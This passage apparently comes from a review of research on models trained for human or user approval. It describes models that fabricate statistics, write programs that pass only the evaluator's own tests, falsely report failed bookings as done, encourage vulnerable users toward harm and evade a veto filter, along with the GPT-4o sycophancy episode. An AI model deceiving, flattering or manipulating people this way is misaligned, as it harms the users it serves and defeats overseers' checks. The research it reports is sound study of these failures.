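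The evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. Readers more often said they were 100 percent sure that a wrong answer was right. The students' confidence mostly rose to 75 percent, perhaps because they knew that the exercises were hard and that a program could contain a hidden bug.

Error rates rose for 71 percent of the readers in the task-specific run, 76 percent in the general run, and 90 percent of the student programmers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote more varied tests for them. The evidence that errors rose is weaker for programming, because there were only ten students and the result barely reached statistical significance.

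### How the trained models misled people

One reading question was about what would follow from redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals, which are free to read. The starting model and the trained model both chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The starting model argued vaguely that publishers would save on subscriptions. The trained model presented what looked like quotations from the passage, including a named study and estimates of how many billions open access would add to national economies. Wen and colleagues describe this as fabricated statistical evidence. The figures have little bearing on publishers' income, but an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

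The starting model fabricated evidence too, but evaluators sometimes found it irrelevant or nonsensical. Both models also supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage, and the trained model chose more convincing ones. The starting model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained model tended to defend the same option throughout. The trained model's reasoning could still contain a false step, but evaluators were less likely to spot it.

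On programming tasks, the trained model often wrote wrong programs that passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The starting model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the full set.

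The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which are small named pieces of code that a reader can check separately. They contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, which the program passed.

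Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write, but a simpler explanation may be enough. Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and programs that do so will often pass a few more like them, even if the model has learned nothing about the students.

The team also tried to detect the misleading programs from the activations of the model trained for approval, but their detector did little better than chance. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. The difference may be because a model can write a bad program that happens to pass easy tests without representing the program as bad, which would leave the detector nothing to find.

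### Training on the correct answer

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same starting models with a perfect reward. A reading answer earned reward only if it chose the correct option, and a program only if it passed all the tests. People then judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions.

In the control runs, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and any rise in the false positive rate was much smaller than in the original runs. The control therefore isolates the reward as the cause of the original effect. If reinforcement learning made models more persuasive whatever it rewarded, the control models should have misled people about as much as the original models did.

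The reading control is less informative than the programming control, however, because its reward did not depend on the model's arguments. The model's explanations were therefore generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". This means the control differed from the original runs both in rewarding correct answers and in not rewarding persuasion. A reward for correct answers with good explanations might also have made the model's wrong answers more convincing. The programming control avoids this problem because the program is the whole answer. After that training, evaluators were more confident about programs, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

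### A dispute over the missing passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the published code and reran part of the reading experiment. They found that the code cut the passages to a few hundred tokens before giving them to the model. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, GPT-4o judged that the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored the question, the two options and the argument without any of the passage.

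So in most cases neither the model nor the reward model could know the right answer. According to the critique, the original model's accuracy was about 52 percent before training with the general reward and about 50 percent after, which is no better than guessing between two options. In the reweighting formula, there was almost no reward gap between right and wrong answers, but there probably was one between convincing and unconvincing arguments, so training could improve only the arguments.

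Chandna and colleagues found another sign that the model was guessing. When they reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time. The starting model that Wen's team released already chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

They then repaired the setup for the general reward. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave both the model and the reward model the whole passage, and had the model reason before answering. With the same kind of reward, accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The earlier fall in accuracy therefore depended partly on the older model or the original prompts. They lacked the computing budget to find out which.

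Their repair also made cheating harder. The new prompts identified the quotations that matched the passage exactly and included a warning not to trust the others. Fabricated quotations were among the main tactics that Wen and colleagues had reported, and a hurried rater usually has no such help in spotting them. The repair helped the reward model much as the white lines helped people judge the robot's grasp. It is good evidence that a well-informed scorer can teach a model to answer correctly, but weaker evidence about scorers who can't check.

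The original team defended the missing text as part of the design. They replied that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that the judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the passages. They also said that popular training software often shortens texts and that only the leading companies can afford to train on long ones. They still considered the deception unintended, because they hadn't prompted, fine-tuned or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive anyone. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions these limits, so they look like bugs.

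The defense is reasonable for the reward model, since raters often can't check what they read. It is weaker for the model itself, because a developer who wants answers about a document would normally let the model read it. The reading experiment is best understood as a test of what training does when the model can't find the right answer and the scorer can't recognize it. That situation can also arise with very hard questions, but it's not typical of feedback training.

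The critique doesn't undermine all of the findings. It included no new human judgments, and the human judges in the original experiment did have the passages. Arguments optimized against a poorly informed reward model still persuaded people who could have checked them, although those people had only three minutes.

The critics also didn't rerun the programming experiment. They found that the experiment's code cut off the exercise description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged shorter, denser programs. But they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming result. That result is therefore the stronger half of the evidence, even though it comes from only ten evaluators.

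Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that the experiment shows how often it happens with paid annotators.

As in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, approval rose together with misleading language in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF. Afterwards, evaluators gave more than 80 percent of its answers the top rating, a 48 percent increase. On one benchmark, Marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results measure the model's language and evaluators' satisfaction, so they don't show whether anyone came to believe something false.

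### Whether the model already knew the tactics

The experiment fits the claim's fourth step, that training only has to make what the model already does more likely. The starting model already fabricated evidence, and the trained model did it more convincingly. Reinforcement learning also used only 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming exercises, far fewer than the about 31,000 prompts in InstructGPT's last stage. But the reading run needed so little training partly because the model had almost nothing else to learn.

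It is harder to say where the habit of fabricating evidence came from. The team started with a base Llama 2 model, but fine-tuned it on 531 examples before training it on feedback. The examples were answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate as a way to supervise unreliable experts. In a debate over two options, someone has to defend the wrong one. Wen and colleagues don't say whether they kept only arguments for correct answers. If they also kept arguments for wrong answers, the model was trained to argue for false conclusions before it received any reward. Even if they kept only those for correct answers, a model that learns to write like someone who has read the whole passage, but sees only its opening, may well invent supporting details.

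The programming model's history is even less clear. The team says it used the base version of Llama 2 but doesn't say which version of DeepSeek-Coder it used. The description of the released model, *MisleadLM-code* (Wen, 2024), gives only the name and size, so DeepSeek-Coder may already have had instruction training. Its fine-tuning examples were correct programs, so they are unlikely to have taught it to mislead anyone.

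The programming tactics also need less knowledge of people than the reading tactics. Reinforcement learning can learn by trial and error to pass a few easy tests, much as the robot learned to block the camera. The drop in readability is harder to explain because no person or reward model scored it. Perhaps programs that handled the easy cases one by one also tended to be tangled, so training favored both traits. The limit on program length could also have made the programs less readable.

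Prior knowledge probably matters more for persuasive arguments, but the knowledge that matters may only be general fluency and familiarity with what evidence looks like, which a model also needs to argue honestly. The experiment can't separate that from knowledge of how people are misled.

It also can't show how common the tactics were before training. The team measured readability across many wrong programs, but illustrated the reading tactics with selected examples and didn't count how often each appeared in the two models' answers. The trained model's consistent arguments may have been rare but present in the starting model's samples, or they may have developed gradually as training reinforced slightly better ones.

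Researchers could estimate the base rate by sampling a thousand arguments per question from the starting model, keeping the one the reward model scores highest, and showing it to new evaluators with the same three-minute limit. If these arguments misled people as often as the trained model's did, training amplified tactics the starting model already had. If they misled people much less often, reinforcement learning must have developed the tactics further.

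## Training on approval from users

Unlike most paid raters, users judge replies to their own messages, often after telling the chatbot how they feel and what they hope to hear. Training on their thumbs-up clicks can therefore teach a model to adapt its replies to the person rating them. Companies can also collect these clicks for free.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on user approval. They simulated the users because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people's reactions would have been costly and possibly unethical.

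### Four roles and a simulated audience

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already been through safety training. The researchers gave it four roles:

- As a therapy chatbot, it talked to people who wanted to drink, gamble, steal or act on some other harmful urge, and who gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them.
- As a booking assistant, it tried to reserve flights, hotels or tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about one.
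- As an adviser, it answered people who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. Those who went ahead reported a good experience, which could raise their later ratings.
- As a general assistant, it answered political questions from users who preferred replies that matched their ideology.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these roles. A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users, except in the adviser role, where GPT-4o-mini played them because the researchers found it more realistic. The model playing the user read the conversation and a short description of the user, then rated the latest reply from 1 to 10. One description was of a user who wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend.

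The training algorithm was a repeated form of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which learns from single replies marked as good or bad. This suits thumbs-up data, since users rarely compare two replies to the same message. In each round, the current model held 160 conversations per environment. The researchers used the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up examples and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down examples, without adding any manipulative replies for the model to copy. They trained the model on both sets and started the next round with the updated model.

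### Harmful replies within a few rounds

Before training, the model almost always behaved well as a therapist and booking assistant. It sometimes gave bad advice as an adviser, and it already agreed a good deal with users' politics. Within a few rounds of training, it learned harmful behavior in all four roles, which became more extreme as training continued.

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medication from her pharmacy to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep anyone from noticing. As a booking assistant, the model claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, kept asking for details as if nothing had happened, or suggested that the trip might be a bad idea. As an adviser, it left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. Harmful behavior also increased when the researchers repeated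 the training with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The booking lies required less theory of mind than they appear to. They depended on what the user couldn't see, but the assistant's instructions stated that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. The model therefore didn't have to infer this, a step that models often miss when a prompt leaves the information out. The lies also violated an instruction not to invent booking details.

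These results cast some doubt on whether a low base rate of harmful replies protects a model. Such replies were rare in three of the four roles, yet a few rounds of selecting ten conversations in 160 were enough to start a shift toward them. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO may be good at picking up small differences that earn some harmless replies slightly higher ratings. Over several rounds, slightly more understanding replies about gambling could then turn into permission to gamble.

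The low starting rate may also reflect safety training more than a lack of prior ability. A base model trained on thousands of novels and forum posts can surely write a friend's excuse for having one more drink. Safety training might have made such replies rare without removing the ability to write them, in which case training on approval would have brought them back. The researchers didn't test the Llama 3 base model, so they can't say how often it would have encouraged these users.

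### Finding the vulnerable 2 percent

Most people who talk to a therapy chatbot about their drinking probably don't want encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rewarded encouragement of the harmful behavior, and others, who rewarded advice against it. The model saw notes about each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. Notes on gameable users described people who, for example, depended heavily on the chatbot or followed suggestions without question, while notes on the others described people who made their own decisions.

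When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to treat nearly everyone else appropriately. An example with invented ratings shows why training can favor this behavior. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and a warning 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and a warning 8. A model that always warns earns an average of 7.90, one that always encourages earns 2.14, and one that encourages only the gameable users earns 8.02. The last model beats the first by only 0.12 points on average, but by 6 points in each conversation with a gameable user, and training compares individual conversations.

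The model has to tell the two groups apart to earn the highest reward. Ordinary text is an obvious source of that skill, since novels, advice columns and accounts of fraud all describe people who are easily led. A model that already knew the signs that someone is easily led would only need to learn that encouragement pleases such people.

An appendix to the paper tests how much the signs matter. Williams and colleagues made half of the users gameable and changed how the model could recognize them:

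- In the first version, they removed the notes but left clear hints in the messages. A gameable user might ask whether a few cigarettes would really be so terrible, while another user described being ashamed of smoking. The model learned harmful behavior faster than it had with the notes.
- In the second version, the messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had one reply in which to act but had no trouble when the conversation lasted two turns.
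- In the third version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could learn who was gameable only from what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the others.
- In the fourth version, the notes differed only in a favorite color. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue.

The model learned the color rule faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. It must have learned from the ratings that people who like red want encouragement to gamble, because no text could have taught it that. What it had already learned about gullibility seems, if anything, to have slowed it down. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" makes a safety-trained model more cautious, so it tries fewer harmful replies.

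This is good evidence that training can teach a model whom to target without any prior knowledge of vulnerability, but it doesn't show that such knowledge is useless. The color was a perfectly reliable sign, whereas signs of vulnerability in real conversations are faint and varied. A model that understood people could learn those signs from fewer examples. Even the color version relied on pretraining, because the model had to recognize a lucky red armband and a red stethoscope cover as the same kind of clue and know how to write an encouraging reply. The appendix experiment varies only how the model recognizes its targets, not how well it can persuade them.

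The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and it often mentioned the user's dependence on its guidance. In one rare case, it wrote that it wanted to exploit the user's vulnerabilities. These passages show that the model connected the user's trait with the advice, but they are weak evidence of a plan, because the instructions pressed the model to keep explaining its motives and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

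### Safety training and filtering

Developers rarely train on users' approval alone, so Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed examples from two public safety datasets, one of them Anthropic's hh-rlhf, into each round of training. This didn't reduce harmful behavior by much, even when the safety examples made up 75 percent of the training data, probably because a model can learn to refuse the harmful requests in a safety dataset and still encourage a dependent user whose notes look nothing like those requests.

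The second safeguard was a "veto model", a copy of GPT-4o-mini that read each conversation and removed harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a short instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but none of the four versions was clearly best.

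On booking tasks, the veto stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. But the model learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The veto model often missed this steering, even though it could see the error and its instructions listed hiding errors as a form of deception. Shapira and colleagues' penalty on agreement would also risk teaching the model manipulation that the penalty doesn't catch.

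Filtering failed differently in the therapy role. The veto model caught most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the rest looked harmless or borderline, but the model trained on them still became harmful. Perhaps training on slightly too indulgent replies makes the model more indulgent in general, so it produces worse replies in the next round, and the filter again keeps only the mildest.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior. The researchers ran trained models on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language, and many scored about the same as the starting model. When only 2 percent of therapy users in training had been gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the starting model's. The tests contain no notes about dependent users, so they don't include the situation in which the model misbehaves. Models trained with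 added safety data sometimes scored better than the starting model, even though they still encouraged harmful behavior.

### What simulated users can stand in for

The main objection to the study is that a language model simulated its users. A real person who hears that stealing medication is a clever plan may be alarmed, or may later regret the advice and stop using the chatbot, whereas the simulator was instructed to like encouragement. The simulator and the model in training also started as the same network, which may have made the simulator's preferences unusually easy to satisfy.

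Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the setup are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful choices that always turn out well. They say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. The result with 2 percent of users means that only a few real people need to reward harmful replies for manipulation to emerge. Williams and colleagues also point to Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which paid evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training. They argue that human evaluators are harder to exploit in that setting because the model can't adapt to each one.

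The first reply is only partly convincing. Few would deny that at least one user in fifty sometimes wants permission to do something harmful, but the 2 percent experiment also gave the model plain notes about who those people were, and real users don't come with such notes. The appeal to Wen's experiment is weaker now that Carroll has co-written the critique of its reading task, though the programming result still stands.

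The use of simulated users matters less for the claim about raters than one might expect. The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the prompts, so the study assumes that some people reward encouragement and tests what training does as a result. It provides evidence on the claim's fourth step, that training amplifies what earns approval, but it can't show that a model's knowledge of real people is accurate.

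Real products offer some circumstantial support. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. But these are companion apps, which may attract more vulnerable people.

### Customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of competition, gives a better sense of scale because its simulated audiences were not instructed to reward anything harmful. El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and each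 picked one.

One form of training taught the model to write more like the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each audience member had said. After text feedback, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 percent of contests against their untrained versions, where 50 percent would mean no gain.

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for misleading or harmful content. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

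| Task and problem | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresented product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

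Nine of the ten rates rose. The abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which look much larger than the changes in the rates themselves. Its 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen3's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama 3.1's rate fell by 28.9 percent. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama 3.1, but they come from different training methods, and the second amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024.

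Llama 3.1's share of contests won rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 0.3 points, so deception can't have won many of the extra sales. Most of the gain must have come from better or more appealing writing, with false details as a side effect. In one example, the trained model added that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description never mentioned. The model may have invented the detail because specific pitches sell better, and GPT-4o-mini had no evidence that it was false.

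The sales gain carried over to people. Participants compared pairs of descriptions and chose the trained Llama model's version as more likely to make them buy in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), close to the gain in simulation. This is a useful check on simulated audiences, at least for judging product descriptions. But the participants weren't spending money, and El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalize invented facts.

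The harmful side effects depended partly on the audience. When the researchers replaced the biographies with bare demographic profiles, the models still won more contests, and misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased. But on average, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. Approval can evidently reward a model for better writing as well as for worse behavior.

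### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained its short-lived April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on the approval of real users. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public account of what went wrong. OpenAI published a longer account on May 2.

Besides the thumbs-up signal, the update included better use of memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial in testing. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals at once and adjusts how much each counts, so the main signal could lose influence.

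A calculation with invented numbers shows how changing the weights on two reward signals could make a model flatter more, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 1 point lower than a frank one, and users' clicks score it 1 point higher. If the main signal counts for 60 percent of the total, the flattering reply scores 0.2 lower overall. If it counts for 40 percent, the flattering reply scores 0.2 higher. By the reweighting formula, with β = 4 and a model that flatters 20 percent of the time, the first mixture lowers the rate to 10 percent and the second raises it to 36 percent. OpenAI hasn't published how it weighted its signals, so this example illustrates only the mechanism it described.

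OpenAI's standard evaluations and small trials with users (A/B tests) looked good before the launch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, but its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It decided to launch because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

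The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked the updated ChatGPT model for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them.

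The episode shows that approval from real users can favor flattery on a very large scale, which studies with simulated users can't show and studies with paid evaluators support only indirectly. It was not a controlled experiment, though, and OpenAI published no measurements of flattery before and after the update. In its first account, OpenAI said it had put too much weight on short-term feedback and described thumbs-up data as a regular part of its training. In its second, it said that signal had been added in this update.

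Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory let Williams and colleagues' model single out dependent users, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that GPT-4o learned to target anyone.

We can't tell from the GPT-4o case whether knowledge from pretraining made the flattery easy to learn. Both versions had presumably learned from much the same pretraining text, so comparing them can't reveal what that text contributed. The earlier version had also been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may already have led it to flatter users fairly often. If so, the new signal only had to amplify that habit.

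The update also complicates the question of who is responsible for sycophancy. Yang and colleagues object to explanations that trace it to users' preferences, partly because developers gain from the extra engagement while users bear most of the risks. Users liked the new model in testing, but OpenAI decided how much weight to give their clicks and launched the model despite its own testers' unease.

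Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some users try new models early and to give its testers' impressions more weight. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily in training. That should help when people later regret a flattering reply, as someone might after quitting a job on a chatbot's advice. It would do less about flattery that people keep enjoying, because their satisfaction would stay high.

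## Persuasive skill from pretraining and from training to persuade

The models trained on hurried evaluators' judgments became more convincing as a side effect of being trained to win approval. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to persuade and measured how much people's opinions changed. They also compared models with very different amounts of pretraining, which gives some idea of how persuasive a model is before anyone trains it to persuade.

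### Nineteen models and 707 issues

The largest set of trials comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with a total of 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a stance on one of 707 political issues by answering three questions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, averaging nine minutes, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of the stance, and rated their agreement again.

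The persuasive effect is the difference between these people's average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. It was 9.4 points for the average condition. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained, so people were not just being polite to the chatbot.

The table shows how much different changes to the models or their instructions added to this effect.

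| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, open models with identical dialogue training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the pretraining compute, companies' own chat models | 0.32 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
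| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model, companies' own chat models | 0.63 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.43 |

### What more pretraining adds

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining, which grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the largest used about 5,000 times as much compute as the smallest. At 1.83 points for each tenfold increase, that difference corresponds to almost 7 points.

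Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned all the open models on the same 100,000 ordinary dialogues, so the differences between them come from pretraining. This is good evidence that pretraining contributes to persuasiveness, but it doesn't show what the larger models had learned. They may have understood people better, or just known more about housing policy and written better sentences.

Compute was a poor predictor of how persuasive the companies' own chat models were, and each of these models had gone through different later training. By outside estimates, OpenAI used over five times as much compute to pretrain GPT-4.5 as GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by 11.8. The two versions of GPT-4o tested were the same scale, so the researchers attribute the 3.50-point gap between them to OpenAI's later training. That gap is larger than the 3.19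 points their trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. They can't say which part of the training was responsible.

The study calls models without persuasion training "base", but all of them had been trained further after pretraining. The open models had learned from the 100,000 dialogues, and the companies' models were finished products. The study therefore measures how the results of pretraining differ between models after some later training has made them usable, not how persuasive pretraining alone makes a model.

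### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. One was supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect (best-of-N sampling). Some conversations used both methods.

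The reward model added 2.32 points on average, about as much as the open models' trend predicts for 18 times the compute. It raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made the model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on successful conversations added almost nothing, and combining the methods gave no extra benefit. The fine-tuning may have helped so little because some conversations succeeded when the participant was easy to persuade, and the same arguments would work less well on other people.

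The reward model helped the companies' chat models much less. It made no difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose from 20 replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, so the reward model has less variety to choose from.

Picking the most persuasive of several replies helps more when the replies vary more in strength. If the persuasive strengths of a model's possible replies at some turn follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 12 replies will be about 1.6 points stronger than the average one. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the gain is about 0.5 points. Selecting with a real reward model gives a smaller gain in both cases because it sometimes misses the strongest reply.

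This explanation fits the finding that post-training can narrow the range of solutions a model produces, but the researchers offer it only as a possibility. Another possibility is that the companies' training had already made persuasive replies more common. The average reply would then be closer to the best one, and selecting the best one would help less even if the replies still varied in other ways.

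### Facts, true and false

The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. The most effective was to focus on facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies based on psychological research did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties the stance to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

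Tailoring helped only a little. It added at most 1 point, whether the researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, fine-tuned it on conversations that included personal details, or gave those details to the reward model. This matches the results of MindGames, the persuasion game in which o3 did well against people by giving them a lot of information and asking few questions.

These results suggest that much of a model's persuasiveness comes from general knowledge of the subject and an ability to produce arguments quickly. They are weaker evidence that it exploits quirks of human psychology. But a model could know a good deal about people and still carry out deep canvassing badly.

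Hackenburg and colleagues also used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in the conversations. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. They see information as a key reason the reward model worked, since the reward model also raised the number of claims. But it added only 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.30 points each, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the reward model must also have helped in other ways, such as through better arguments or claims that mattered more to the listener.

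More persuasive models were often less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were rated accurate when it was told to give facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points and nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

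Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the messages more persuasive. When the researchers told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. The errors were more likely a byproduct of making many claims. The distinction matters less to someone grading answers, because a model can earn a higher grade for a longer list of claims even if a third of them are wrong.

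### Size and single messages

An earlier trial had suggested that model size matters less. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. They assigned 25,982 American adults to read one message from a model, one written by a person, or nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, then among the strongest models available, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human-written messages.

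The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, is consistent with the steady gains in the conversation trials. Both studies found that persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of scale. In the message trial, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points, so returns diminish because each further gain of that size requires a model with ten times as many parameters. The two slopes aren't directly comparable, since the message trial measured scale in parameters and the conversation trials measured it in compute.

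The larger models' advantage in the message trial came mostly from completing the task. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Some small models often failed, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, wrote especially poor messages. When the researchers adjusted for these scores, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The strongest models already had perfect scores, so the researchers did not expect single messages to become much more persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a similar pattern in another experiment, where the smallest model was worse than larger ones at making its language more or less persuasive when told to.

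A pilot for this trial offers the best evidence here that little training is needed to bring out persuasive skill. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each on 10,000 general examples from a different public dataset, none chosen to teach persuasion. In a test with 2,325 people, these versions were about as persuasive as Meta's instruction-tuned version, which had gone through much more elaborate training. The pilot used only 30 messages per model, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, 10,000 ordinary examples seem to have been enough to bring out whatever persuasive ability Llama 2 had.

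A conversation gives a model more opportunity to persuade than a single message, because the model can answer objections and add arguments. In the 2025 trials, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. The trials that found an advantage for conversation were much larger, so they are better evidence on this point.

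### Language models against people

Comparisons with human persuaders help show how large these effects are. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz with 1,242 participants, who were either quiz takers or persuaders. Quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. While answering, most could chat with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they paid human persuaders when they succeeded.

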